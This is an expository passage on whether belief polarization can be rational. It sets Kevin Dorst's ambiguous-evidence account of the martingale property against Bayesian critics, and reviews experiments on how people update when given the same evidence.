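The martingale property, also called Reflection, requires your present probability for a claim to equal your present expectation of your later probability. Dorst illustrates it with a coin in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. You think the coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70 per cent of the time, and you are about to see one toss. You should give heads a probability of 0.6, halfway between 0.5 and 0.7.

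| Result of the toss | Chance | Later probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3/5 | 5/12 |
| Tails | 2/5 | 5/8 |

Your expected later probability is therefore

(3/5 × 5/12) + (2/5 × 5/8) = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

which is where you started. The toss will certainly change your mind a little, but you cannot expect it to move you in one direction rather than the other. If you could, you would already have a reason to move.

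The property does allow people to foresee that they will disagree more. Anyone who knew what Cara and Dan thought of the news site could have predicted that its report on the library would widen the gap between them from 0.2 to at least 0.7, whether it confirmed or denied the closure. But without knowing what the site would report, no one could have predicted which of them would end up believing the rumour.

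### A university, a town and a book

Dorst thinks that people can often predict which way their beliefs will shift, too. He went to a liberal university in a liberal city, while a friend stayed in a conservative town. Neither then had a strong view on whether guns make people safer, but both could have guessed that five years later the friend would be more inclined to believe that they do, and Dorst less inclined. Dorst could also tell, before opening either book, that Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* would make him more optimistic about the economic system and that Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century* would make him less optimistic.

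In another of Dorst's examples, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study in 1961. He had no opinion on whether there is a real distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on the world. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict what he would come to believe at each. Cohen could not follow the advice a Bayesian might give, that anyone who expects good arguments to persuade them should change their mind straight away. His present opinion could not match both predictions, and choosing a university gave him no evidence about the distinction.

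These predictions are less reliable in politics. Dorst cites a study in which 30.3 per cent of college students became more liberal and 16.8 per cent became more conservative, so a new student should not be sure of becoming more liberal. One of his readers adds that liberals may be more likely to go to college. That could explain why graduates are liberal, but not why students' views change after they arrive.

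A standard Bayesian can also accept the predictions and deny that the later opinions are rational. If you know that a drug will convince you that you can fly, you have no reason to start believing it now. The martingale property applies only to later opinions that you expect to be reasonable responses to evidence. Dorst is reluctant to call the predicted opinions irrational, because his own views on guns were as predictable as his friend's. He thinks it is incoherent to believe that guns make people less safe and also that this belief is irrational.

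### Two issues that stand or fall together

Some people cannot predict which side they will join but can still predict something about their later opinions. Dorst describes a student, Nathan, who gives a probability of 50 per cent to the claim that abortion is wrong and 50 per cent to the claim that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he also gives a probability of 50 per cent to their being either both true or both false.

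Nathan knows that most people who take up politics become Republicans who accept both claims or Democrats who reject both. Suppose he thinks he has at least a 40 per cent chance of joining each party, and that once he joins he will be at least 70 per cent sure of its pair of answers. In either pair the claims have the same truth value, so his expected later probability that they do is at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, higher than his present 0.5.

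Nathan might already see some connection between the issues, so Dorst also gives a more general argument. It uses the covariance between two claims, which is the probability that both are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. The covariance is zero if the claims are independent and positive if each makes the other more likely. The argument has two premises:

1. Nathan does not expect the covariance he assigns to the two claims to fall.
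2. He expects his later opinions to go together, so that if he becomes more confident of one claim, he will probably become more confident of the other.

These premises are incompatible with the martingale property, which implies that

present covariance = expected later covariance + covariance between his later opinions

The last term is positive by the second premise, so the expected later covariance must be lower than the present one. This contradicts the first premise.

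The second premise is hard to dispute, since people's views on such issues tend to go together. The first is weaker than it looks. Dorst defends it by saying that Nathan would otherwise have to expect to become increasingly confident that if abortion is wrong, guns do not increase safety. This is right if Nathan starts by treating the claims as independent, but not if he starts by thinking they are closely connected.

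Suppose he has an even chance of joining each party. As a Republican he would give 70 per cent to both claims being true and 10 per cent to each of the other three combinations, and as a Democrat he would give 70 per cent to both being false and 10 per cent to each of the others. Either way, he would be 80 per cent sure that the claims are both true or both false. If he is already 80 per cent sure of this, he expects no change in that confidence and satisfies the martingale property. The covariance he assigns to the claims will fall from 0.15 to 0.06, but only because he becomes surer whether each claim is true. He will never think that either claim counts against the other.

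This partly supports the reply that a person who knows the parties' positions has already updated. Nathan learned long ago that one party accepts both claims and the other rejects both. If he thinks that one party is probably right about most things, he should have raised his probability then. But a rise from 50 to only 55 per cent would not be enough, because he would still expect to go higher. To start at 80 per cent, he would have to think that each party's answers on abortion and guns are very likely to be both right or both wrong, and few undecided students seem likely to think so.

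A survey could try to find out, but Dorst points out that people may reject the statement "abortion is wrong if and only if guns increase safety" even if their other opinions commit them to it, because it suggests that the two issues are connected.

### Evidence that is hard to interpret

Dorst avoids the conclusion that predictable polarization is irrational by rejecting the assumption that rational people can always be sure what their evidence supports. In *Rational Polarization* he calls evidence ambiguous when the rational response to it includes being unsure what the rational response is.

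His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits a string of letters and gaps, as "planet" fits P?A?ET. She knows that the string has a solution if a fair coin landed heads and no solution if it landed tails. If she finds a word, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one.

Suppose Haley finds half the words that exist. A standard Bayesian who knew only that she had failed to find a word would lower her probability that there is one from 1/2 to 1/3. Dorst thinks Haley can do better, because she may respond to subtle hints that a string has a solution even if she cannot be sure she has detected any. In his simplified model, the hints are present exactly when there is a word.

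| What happens | Chance | Standard Bayesian's probability of a word | Haley's probability of a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

Haley is never less accurate than the standard Bayesian, and she is more accurate when she misses a word. But she violates the martingale property, because her probability that there is a word starts at 1/2 and she expects it to end at about 0.58. On average, it rises by 0.33 when there is a word and falls by only 0.17 when there is none.

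Haley can respond to a hint without knowing that she has received it. Dorst compares this to humility, since people can be humble without knowing it. Haley may know that her probability is 2/3 and still doubt that 2/3 is the rational response. If she were certain that she always responded rationally, she could infer from the 2/3 that there was a word.

Dorst counts a change of opinion as rational if, before it happens, the person would rather leave any decision to their later self than make it now. This is equivalent to expecting their later opinions to be at least as accurate as their current ones on every reasonable measure. He proves that this standard and the martingale property are equivalent when evidence is never ambiguous. When the evidence is ambiguous and the change of opinion meets the standard, the martingale property always fails for some claim.

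### How helpful steps add up to a large mistake

Suppose Haley does 100 of these puzzles, each with its own coin, and 50 of the coins land heads. She finds 25 words, misses 25, and correctly finds nothing in the other 50 strings. Her average probability of heads is 58 per cent. If she treats the coins as independent, she will be about 97 per cent sure that more than half of them landed heads. Before she began, she was 46 per cent sure of this, and she could have predicted that she would change her mind.

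Haley cannot meet Dorst's strict standard at every step. Dorst proves that if she would trust each later self over the one before, she would also trust the last over the first. But at the start she thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true, so she would not trust a last self who was sure to be 97 per cent confident of it.

He therefore relaxes the standard, so that a step is rational if the person expects it to improve her decisions about the questions she should care about. Haley cares about the coins, not the letters, and she forgets each string once she has studied it. While looking at the string, she wondered whether her probability should be 1/3 or 2/3. Once she forgets it, she can't reconsider, so she keeps the probability she reached and is willing to trust the next search. Each time, she expects the next step to make her more accurate about the coins and the later steps to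 make her less accurate. After taking that step, she expects the following one to make her more accurate.

Thomas does the same puzzles, except that his strings have solutions when the coins land tails. He ends up almost sure that fewer than half landed heads. Both of them foresaw this disagreement, so learning of it gives neither much reason to change their mind. They could narrow the disagreement by telling each other which words they had found, but only if they could remember them. Dorst thinks that his university made him better at recognizing evidence that guns make people less safe, and that the town made his friend better at recognizing evidence that guns make people safer.

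Searching a study for flaws is much like searching for a word. Kelly thinks that people who know they look harder at unwelcome evidence should become less confident. Dorst thinks they can know this and still rationally move towards the view they already hold, because a flaw is easier to interpret than a failure to find one. They also have a reason to examine the unwelcome study, since they are better at finding its flaws. One search has a small effect. In Dorst's example, someone who is 25 per cent confident that guns increase safety expects to be 24.2 per cent confident after examining a study that supports this claim.

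Dorst explains the influence of books in a similar way. Someone might argue that a man had no gun on a Monday because he has a gun only at weekends. That argument is valid. It would be invalid if the premise were that he has a gun every weekend, but the mistake is easy to miss. If good arguments are easier to recognize as good than bad arguments are to recognize as bad, a reader can expect a one-sided book to be persuasive.

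### The experiment with words and marbles

Dorst tested part of this theory on 250 English speakers recruited online, and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant judged four coin tosses. Some saw word puzzles like Haley's or Thomas's. Others saw a marble drawn from an urn, which contained one black marble and one of another colour if the coin had landed one way, and two marbles of the other colour if it had landed the other way. A black marble shows how the coin landed, while a marble of the other colour is only weak evidence. That evidence is not ambiguous, though, because anyone who knows Bayes' rule can work out that it leaves a 1/3 probability that the urn contains a black marble. The marbles therefore controlled for the possibility that people react too little to weak evidence.

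| Task | Average confidence in heads before | Average confidence in heads after |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle has a solution if heads | 50.4% | 57.7% |
| Puzzle has a solution if tails | 49.6% | 36.3% |
| Urn may give a black marble if heads | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Urn may give a black marble if tails | 50.1% | 48.1% |

The two puzzle groups ended about 21 percentage points apart and the two marble groups about 6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between these gaps was 7.2 to 22.6 points. One of Dorst's six main predictions was that the heads group with puzzles would end higher than the heads group with marbles, but that result was not statistically significant. He also changed his main statistical analysis after registering his plan, though both versions support the same conclusion.

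The evidence that people picked up hints is weaker. Participants who said they had found no word were on average 42 per cent confident that there was one when there was, and 39 per cent confident when there was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many who said they had found a word were not certain of it, so Dorst tried counting only complete certainty as a find. The averages were then 52 and 45 per cent, a statistically significant difference, but he had not planned this analysis in advance.

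The experiment shows that an outsider can predict which way people's beliefs will move but, as Dorst acknowledges, it doesn't show that the participants could. A standard Bayesian who underestimated her own skill might have moved the same way. Suppose she expects to find only one in five of the words that exist, but in fact finds half. After a failed search, she lowers her probability that a word exists only to 0.44, and across all her searches it averages 0.58, the same as Haley's. She would not have expected this drift, and it would stop once she learned how good she was at the puzzles.

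### Is Haley really rational?

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends the standard view by arguing that Haley's uncertainty belongs in her prior. Before the search, she can assign a probability to every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word. Bayes' rule then gives a definite answer whatever she observes, and the martingale property holds. The essay also objects that being "word-like" in Dorst's model just means having a solution. The relevant fact, it argues, is whether the string seems word-like to Haley, which she can observe.

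For example, suppose Haley has a hunch after each failed search, and her hunches are right two thirds of the time. Her probability that there is a word should then be 1/2 if her hunch is that there is one and 1/5 if her hunch is that there isn't. Updating this way makes her more accurate than ignoring her hunches would. Her expected later probability is still 1/2, so sensitivity to hints does not by itself produce drift.

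Dorst anticipates this kind of objection and replies that it assumes people who can distinguish two situations at all can distinguish them with certainty. Haley, for example, might be unsure even of what her hunch was. According to the essay, real people will violate the martingale property because nobody can keep track of so many combinations of possible evidence, but each violation is a sign that they have fallen short of full rationality. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics and much of the psychology, but disagree about whether an ideal reasoner always knows what she has observed. Danenberg likewise places Dorst among those who defend the rationality of polarization outside the standard Bayesian framework.

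*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating one's own reasoning like any other instrument cannot coherently accommodate rational uncertainty about what rationality requires. It then sketches a Bayesian account of self-doubt that doesn't involve such uncertainty. If an account of this kind covers Haley, she doubts her word-finding much as she might doubt a thermometer, and the martingale property should apply to her after all.

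Haley could also use her own numbers to correct the drift. After a failed search, her average probability that the string has a word is 0.44, although only a third of those strings have one. If she subtracted 0.11 from her probability after each failed search, her average squared error would fall from 0.083 to 0.074, and her expected later probability would return to 1/2. Dorst assumes that she has no better rule, but she could follow this one just by writing down a number and subtracting from it. He could reply that she does not know how much to subtract, but then it is unclear how she could know how far she would drift.

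A comment on the LessWrong essay tries to show that the drift would guarantee Dorst a loss. Suppose Dorst is now 50 per cent confident that the coin landed heads but expects to be 52 per cent confident after the search. The commenter would pay him 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads, and 48 cents for the promise of a similar ticket on tails after the search. The two tickets would cost the commenter 98 cents and together always pay $1. But Dorst can refuse the second sale, because he now thinks a ticket on tails is worth 50 cents.

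However, the commenter could wait and buy the second ticket at whatever price Haley then considered fair. With the numbers in Dorst's model, the commenter would lose money when there was no solution to find.

The commenter would still gain about 8 cents a search on average. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit Haley shows only that nobody can guarantee her a loss with bets whose terms are fixed in advance.

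Even if each of Haley's steps is rational, she may have reason to distrust her conclusion. She found 25 words, which is exactly what she should have expected if half the coins had landed heads. Roussos and Hattiangadi (2022), in *A Sceptical Puzzle for Bayesians*, raise a related worry about standard Bayesians. If rational people can polarize, nobody can tell from the inside whether they are converging on the truth or on a falsehood, and the outcome depends partly on the luck of their priors. Knowing this gives a person some evidence that their reasoning may be faulty, even if they have never met anyone who disagrees. Dorst hopes that people can admit their polarization is predictable and keep their convictions, but on this view admitting it should make them less sure.

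### Could people in the other models see it coming?

The standard Bayesian models pass the martingale test. Dorst puts Singer and colleagues' model in a different group, in which people can expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction but should also expect to become less accurate. Jurors forget reasons that bear on the verdict itself, whereas Haley forgets only letters, which doesn't change her opinions about the coins.

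Singer and colleagues' model implies that a juror who understood coherence-minded forgetting could foresee her own view hardening, although this is an inference from the model's rules and not one of their results. Mona starts with reasons of +3, +1 and −2, for a balance of +2. Suppose she is about to receive a random reason, equally likely to favour guilt or innocence, with an average strength of 1. If it favours guilt, she will forget her −2 and end at about +5 on average. If it favours innocence, there is an 86 per cent chance that she will forget it and stay at +2. There is a 14 per cent chance that it will be strong enough to change her mind, in which case she will forget her +1 and end at about −2 on average. She should therefore expect a balance of about +3.2, which is half of 5 + (0.86 × 2) − (0.14 × 2). With unlimited memory, she would expect to stay at +2, so forgetting accounts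 for the whole expected rise.

A balance of reasons is not a probability, so this does not strictly violate the martingale property. But if Mona treats a larger balance as grounds for more confidence, she can expect to become more confident whatever the truth about the accused. An undecided juror is in a better position, because she can predict that she will end up firmly on one side but not which side.

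Limited memory does not always lead people to expect their beliefs to become more extreme. Uma, who followed Wilson's rule for using a small memory, gave deterrence a probability of 0.20 when she was one step below the middle. Her next report would move her to either 0.50 or 0.06, and her own probabilities for the two outcomes give an average of about 0.24. She therefore expected to move slightly back towards the middle, which does not exactly satisfy the martingale property.

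The test does not apply directly to Haghtalab and colleagues' belief functions, which give verdicts without probabilities. Suppose a weather forecaster thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow but must give a verdict, so she says "dry". By tomorrow evening she will know whether it rained, and there is a 40 per cent chance that her verdict will have changed. If "dry" counts as 0 and "rain" as 1, her present verdict is 0 and her expected later verdict is 0.4, but she has done nothing wrong. Likewise, Iris predicts before seeing any cars that all of them will last, and she can foresee that she will learn from experience to check seven parts. She should not be criticized for this.

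The test becomes useful again if people in these models turn their records into probabilities. When Gina treated every conflicting record as a random error, she went from even odds to about 3,000 to 1 in favour of her own view after 10,000 records. She could have predicted this before she and Hugo exchanged anything, because she knew that 51 per cent of the records would be her own and that all of hers supported her. Since she would have reached the same odds whether or not she was right, the records gave her no reason to be so sure.

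## What do people do when given the same evidence?

In the models, people's beliefs move apart if they reason in certain ways. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested whether this happens with real people, usually by giving the same evidence to people on both sides of a question. In most of these experiments, both sides moved a little in the direction of the evidence.

### Repeating the capital-punishment experiment

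*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock 2018) reports three large experiments, one of which included an exact repeat of Lord, Ross and Lepper's study. In the repeat, described in an online appendix, 50 supporters and 68 opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies as the Stanford students, with the dates changed from 1977 to 2012.

The original result replicated, with larger reported shifts in opinion. Supporters found the pro-deterrence study more convincing by 4.1 points, and opponents found the anti-deterrence study more convincing by 2.2. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 2.6 points towards the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it. In the original experiment, the Stanford students had reported moving 1.5 points (supporters) and 1.7 points (opponents).

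These figures, like the original ones, are people's own estimates of how far their views had changed. Several teams since the 1980s have instead compared opinions recorded before and after the experiment, and Guess and Coppock say that none of them found polarization. The results for their own 118 participants also differed on this measure. This may be because people who are asked how a study changed their view use the answer to say which side they are on.

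Without a comparison group, researchers who measure people's beliefs before and after they see evidence can't tell whether a change came from the evidence or from thinking about the subject. To find the effect of the evidence, they have to randomly assign people to see different evidence and compare the groups.

### Evidence for one side at a time

Guess and Coppock did this with three subjects. For gun control, they used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, surveyed in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some saw graphs from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer shootings, some saw graphs showing the reverse, and some saw nothing. For the minimum wage, 1,169 people recruited online each watched two videos. Most saw videos that argued for a rise, against it, or one each way, and the rest saw videos about dull legal requirements.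 For the death penalty, 686 people with clear views read two reports, each of which found that the penalty reduces crime, increases it, or has no clear effect. (The last two totals come from *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects small mistakes in the published paper.)

The table shows the average effects, adjusted for differences in people's backgrounds. The effects for gun control are relative to people who saw no evidence, and those for the other topics are relative to people who saw one item on each side.

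| What people were asked | Their view beforehand | Effect of evidence in favour | Effect of evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support stricter gun laws? | For | +1 percentage point | −7 percentage points |
| | Against | +2 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Best minimum wage (two videos) | For a rise | +$1.40 | −$1.70 |
| | Against a rise | +$0.60 | −$0.70 |
| Support for the death penalty, from 1 to 7 (each report) | For | +0.01 | −0.33 |
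| | Against | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Belief that it reduces crime, from 1 to 7 (each report) | For | +0.12 | −0.36 |
| | Against | +0.31 | −0.20 |

No figure in the table shows what Guess and Coppock call "backlash", a move against the evidence. They also combined four questions about gun policy into an index, and asked people how strongly they favoured a higher minimum wage. Of their 24 estimates for supporters and opponents, 23 had the expected sign. The exception was a tiny effect on the gun-policy index, which hardly responded to any of the evidence. Eleven of the 24 estimates were statistically significant. In the experiments on wages and the death penalty, the effects were somewhat smaller after at least ten days but had not disappeared.

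Belief polarization can happen without backlash, because two sides can move in the same direction and still end up further apart. Two videos in favour of a higher minimum wage widened the gap between supporters and opponents by about 80 cents, because supporters moved further. Two videos against it narrowed the gap by a dollar. Ann and Ben could also move further apart for a while as both moved towards deterrence, and nobody finds this troubling.

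Two of these experiments directly address Lord and colleagues' claim about mixed evidence. Reading one report on each side of the death penalty debate, rather than two inconclusive reports, raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points among both supporters and opponents, although only the opponents' change was statistically significant. If mixed evidence had driven people towards their own side, the opponents' belief should have fallen. But Lord and colleagues expected inconclusive evidence to polarize people too, so this comparison might miss polarization that both kinds of evidence cause equally.

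The minimum-wage experiment avoids that problem because it had a control group, who watched unrelated videos. Compared with the control group, opponents who watched one video on each side wanted a minimum wage 60 cents higher, and supporters wanted one 49 cents higher. Some of the videos mentioned particular wages, which may have pulled everyone's answers in the same direction. With one pairing of videos, opinions were also significantly more spread out than in the control group. Guess and Coppock point out that this would happen if the videos moved everyone the same way but some people further than others.

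The scales may have hidden some polarization. Opponents of the death penalty who read mixed reports rated their support for it at about 1.8 on average, on a scale that starts at 1, so they could hardly have become more opposed. Their belief in deterrence averaged about 2.5, which left it more room to fall, but they still moved towards deterrence when the reports favoured it.

These are also averages, which could hide a few people who moved against the evidence. Guess and Coppock looked for such people by party, ideology and strength of opinion, and found no group that moved that way. The only hint of backlash was among people who said gun control was unimportant to them, and it could easily have been due to chance, given how many comparisons were made.

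### Does evidence ever backfire?

Other studies have had similar results. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) brought together 20 survey experiments on political persuasion. The effects were small, in the intended direction, similar across different groups of people, and lasting. Guess and Coppock cite Wood and Porter, who ran 36 versions of an experiment in which correcting a false belief had seemed to strengthen it. They found that effect in only one version.

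A well-known example of backlash on the death penalty has also failed to replicate. Peffley and Hurwitz found that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when told that it falls disproportionately on black people. In *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan and colleagues looked for this effect in two studies, one of them nationally representative, and did not find it.

In *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019) gave some of their 405 participants statistics against three common reasons for supporting the death penalty (retribution, deterrence and cost). Others read arguments that those reasons clash with people's other values. Agreement with three statements in favour of the penalty fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale after the statistics and by 0.25 after the arguments. This difference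 did not depend noticeably on what people had believed beforehand. But every participant read something against the death penalty, so the experiment cannot show how far opinions would have moved without such material.

Guess and Coppock mention two exceptions, studies in which correcting a vaccine myth made people who were wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate. They also suspect that evidence might divide people in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other. *Confronting Core Issues* describes a test that came closer to such a setting. The researchers asked people which political issues mattered most to them, then used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write arguments against each person's position. People became more convinced of their original view only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

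A Bayesian might explain this as a judgment about the source, since someone who resorts to insults may have no better argument. But anger could equally be the cause, and we cannot tell from the effect alone which explanation is right.

### Why is bias so hard to tell from Bayes' rule?

Guess and Coppock's participants had a lower opinion of studies that contradicted their views, but still moved towards those studies' conclusions. A Bayesian would do the same. Suppose half of all studies of the death penalty are sound and always reach the right answer, and the other half are worthless and reach either answer by chance. Wanda is 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Xavier is only 10 per cent sure. They both read a study that finds no deterrence.

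| | Wanda | Xavier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of deterrence before | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of deterrence after | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Probability that the study is worthless, after | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Wanda has followed Bayes' rule and changed her mind more than Xavier has, but a psychologist who saw only their ratings of the study might accuse her of protecting her opinion. Low ratings for unwelcome studies are therefore weak evidence of bias or polarization.

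It would be more suspicious if people moved against the evidence, but Cara and Dan showed that a Bayesian can do this too. To rule out a Bayesian explanation, a researcher would need to know what each person believed about the source and about every related question. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, concede that no experiment can refute Bayesian updating, because people could always have had suitable priors about something the researchers did not measure.

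Their own theory departs from Bayes' rule. In it, people use what they already believe to decide which side an ambiguous piece of evidence supports, then remember only that interpretation. For example, two people who give a claim probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 read one clear study in its favour and then four ambiguous ones. If a clear study doubles or halves their odds, and they treat each ambiguous study as a clear one, the believer counts all four as support and ends at 0.99, while the doubter counts them as opposition and ends at 0.04. In the model, ambiguous studies carry no information in the long run, and Bayesians who started with the same two probabilities and ignored those studies would have ended at 0.86 and 0.40. Kim made much the same mistake in the bakery when she counted her own interpretation as new support.

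Fryer and colleagues asked 608 people online whether human activity is warming the climate and whether the death penalty deters murder. On each topic, people then rated six summaries of real research, some clear and some ambiguous, and gave their opinion again. Opinions and ratings both ran from −8 to 8. Each extra point of initial belief went with a rating 0.05 to 0.13 points more favourable, so people at opposite ends of the scale would have differed by one or two points in their ratings. Fryer and colleagues say that Bayes' rule allows for this as well.

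The theory and Bayes' rule predict different responses to the summaries. Because the summaries were balanced on average, a simple Bayesian model predicts that people would move towards the middle or stay where they were. Instead, Fryer and colleagues report that more than half of the participants polarized on at least one topic, meaning that they ended further from the average opinion than they started.

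That figure is less striking than it seems. On each topic, 32.9 per cent of people moved outwards. If movement on one topic were unrelated to movement on the other, 55.0 per cent would have moved outwards at least once, and 55.1 per cent did. The experiment therefore gives no sign that some people are generally prone to polarize. Some people would also have drifted outwards by chance, and the experiment can't show how many because it had no group who answered twice without reading the summaries. The spread of opinion across all participants grew significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty.

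They also found that people's prior beliefs influenced how they rated summaries that agreed with them, but had little effect on how they rated summaries that disagreed. This is hard to explain under most theories, including Fryer and colleagues' own. If people mainly look for flaws in unwelcome evidence, as Kelly and Lord and colleagues suppose, prior beliefs should have more effect on ratings of the summaries that disagreed. Fryer and colleagues caution that they may have had too few participants to be sure of the result.

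### Giving people their private experience

Experimenters can partly avoid the problem of unknown priors by giving participants their prior beliefs. Andreoni and Mylovanov did this in *Diverging Opinions* (2012) with 48 students and four urns. Each urn had two compartments, one with green and red balls and the other with white and black balls. Each compartment held three balls of one colour and one of the other. The students had to bet on whether a randomly chosen urn belonged to group 1 or group 2.

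| Urn | Green or red compartment | White or black compartment | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly green | Mostly white | 1 |
| B | Mostly red | Mostly black | 1 |
| C | Mostly green | Mostly black | 2 |
| D | Mostly red | Mostly white | 2 |

Each student first privately saw one ball drawn from the green and red compartment. By itself, this ball's color gives no information about the group, since each group has one urn of each kind. Everyone then watched 14 balls drawn from the white and black compartment. If the first is white, a student who saw green should give group 1 a probability of 0.625, and a student who saw red should give it 0.375. As it becomes clear that the compartment is mostly white, these probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25.

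The students' bets moved apart roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. In other rounds, the public draws came from both compartments, so the students also shared evidence on the question their private balls bore on. In those rounds, the gap between the bets did not grow, and disagreement became less common. This is good evidence for the mechanism that divided Cara and Dan. People with the same prior came to disagree over public evidence because they interpreted it through different private experiences, and enough shared evidence on both questions reduced the disagreement.

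After the last ball, the students learned how many bets everyone had placed on each group and could bet again. Aumann's argument implies that they should now have agreed if they all trusted one another to reason well. But 16 of the 144 final choices went against the majority, which was right in 21 of the 24 rounds. On average, students gave their own earlier bets about 2.6 times as much weight as another student's.

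Much of this came from about a fifth of the students, who had favoured one group after seeing only their private ball, even though the ball gave no information about the group. These students almost ignored everyone else's bets. The remaining students gave their own bets about 50 per cent more weight than other people's, a difference that could be due to chance. Aumann's theorem is therefore a weaker objection to models based on private experience than it seemed, because some people do not treat others' opinions as good evidence.

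The weights also suggest that people might share experience as unequally as Gina and Hugo did. If two people each gave their own experience 2.6 times as much weight as the other's, the other's share would be 28 per cent, well below the 50 per cent at which Haghtalab and colleagues' Theorem 1 stops applying. In a larger group, though, the others' combined weight soon exceeds a person's own, as it did in these groups of six.

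### Giving people a motive

In motivated reasoning, people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true. An experimenter can test for this by giving everyone the same prior information and evidence, but giving only some of them a reason to prefer one answer. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapted version of Jern and colleagues' diagnosis task for this purpose.

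They first repeated the original task on 314 American adults, who saw a chart of how common each disease is and two conflicting test results. When the details of the results should have made people surer of their original diagnosis, 45 per cent became surer, compared with 31 per cent of a control group. An ideal Bayesian's confidence would have risen from 65 to 83 per cent, but the participants' confidence rose, on average, hardly more than the control group's. When the results should have made people less sure, they became considerably less sure.

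A model of a person who can consider only two possible diseases at a time fitted these answers best. In this task, limited thinking made people polarize less than an ideal Bayesian would. This counts against any general claim that mental limits increase polarization. However, the limit here was on how many explanations people could consider, while Mona and Nick were limited in how many reasons they could remember.

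In a larger experiment with 1,206 people, the story was about a problem in the participant's home state, such as acid lakes or a crop pest. Half of them read that their own taxes would go up by 5 per cent if one of the causes turned out to be responsible. This gave them a motive to reject that cause, but it did not noticeably change how they responded to the test results. Among people told of the tax, those who felt the issue was more relevant to them moved slightly towards the answer that would raise their taxes.

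Motives may still have affected which earlier knowledge people brought to the question. Before they saw any test results, liberals and moderates were more likely to blame human activity for acid lakes and soil than the chart warranted, while conservatives favoured neither cause. Among people who found an issue more relevant, initial beliefs also differed somewhat depending on whether one answer would cost them money. Gelpí and colleagues suggest that people differed over what background information was relevant, not over how to interpret the new evidence. This would fit Kelly's point that people with the same data may differ in their wider evidence. But the researchers had not predicted this pattern and found it while exploring their data. The threat of higher taxes in an invented story may also be a weaker motive than party loyalty.

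Experiments with urns and imaginary diseases let researchers calculate what a Bayesian should believe, but few people care about the answer. Dorst's experiment with word puzzles has the same strength and weakness. People care more about real political questions, but they already have beliefs about the sources and related issues that researchers don't know. A better test would use a real question, measure people's trust in each source beforehand, and then randomly vary both the evidence and the motive.

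### Do people forget the other side's reasons?

Singer and colleagues' model depends on people forgetting the weakest reasons against their own side. None of these experiments tested whether people do, because the researchers measured opinions and ratings, not which reasons people could recall later. Gelpí and colleagues leave limited memory to future work. To test this directly, researchers could give people a list of reasons, check that they agreed on the strength of each, and ask weeks later which ones they remembered.

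In the model of coherence-minded forgetting, unwelcome reasons do little to change people's views, while welcome ones easily strengthen them. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, supporters responded much more to unwelcome reports than to welcome ones, and so did opponents when they judged whether the penalty reduces crime. This may be partly because people near the end of a scale have more room to move away from that end than toward it. Two short reports may also have been too few to fill anyone's memory, in which case the model would not predict any forgetting.

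If people forget unwelcome evidence slowly, it should lose its effect over the following weeks. Guess and Coppock found that effects had shrunk after ten days, which is consistent with this, but the effects would also shrink if people forgot welcome and unwelcome evidence equally.

Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, found that people who read a series of scientific studies gave the latest study more weight than earlier ones. In Fryer and colleagues' model, early evidence has the most influence because it determines how people interpret what follows. The coherence-minded juror who heard the case for guilt first also stayed on that side. Later evidence should count for less in both models, so this result supports neither.

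### Which models survive?

Models in which conflicting evidence makes both camps more extreme have less to explain than they once seemed to. Jern and colleagues showed how the Stanford students might have become surer of their views by following Bayes' rule. But if the students only said that their views had changed, the model explains a change that may not have happened. The same problem applies to Baliga and colleagues' model of people who dislike ambiguity. These models could still be right about rarer cases, and the urn experiment shows that people do move apart when their private experiences lead them to interpret the same public evidence in opposite ways.

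Benoît and Dubra's model is harder to judge, even though its main example is capital punishment. In that example, the second mixed study moves people's beliefs apart by only a few percentage points, which a survey with a seven-point scale could easily miss.

These findings do little to challenge Haghtalab and colleagues' models, because nobody in them has to move away from the evidence. When Gina and Hugo exchange records, each ends up with weaker evidence for their view, but neither changes their verdict. Similarly, among people who had favoured stricter gun laws, 93 per cent still did when they saw no evidence, and about 85 per cent did after seeing evidence against such laws. The average moved in the direction of the evidence, but most people gave the same answer as before. Iris and Jack would likewise both learn a little from watching the same car break down, but would keep checking different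 parts.

These results are consistent with persistent disagreement, but they aren't good evidence for it. Replacing two reports against the death penalty with two for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents, which left the gap between them almost unchanged. Bayesians who interpret evidence in the same way might also move roughly in parallel at first, and then agree after reading enough. To tell whether a disagreement would last, researchers would have to give people far more than two reports, over months instead of minutes, and see whether the gap began to close.

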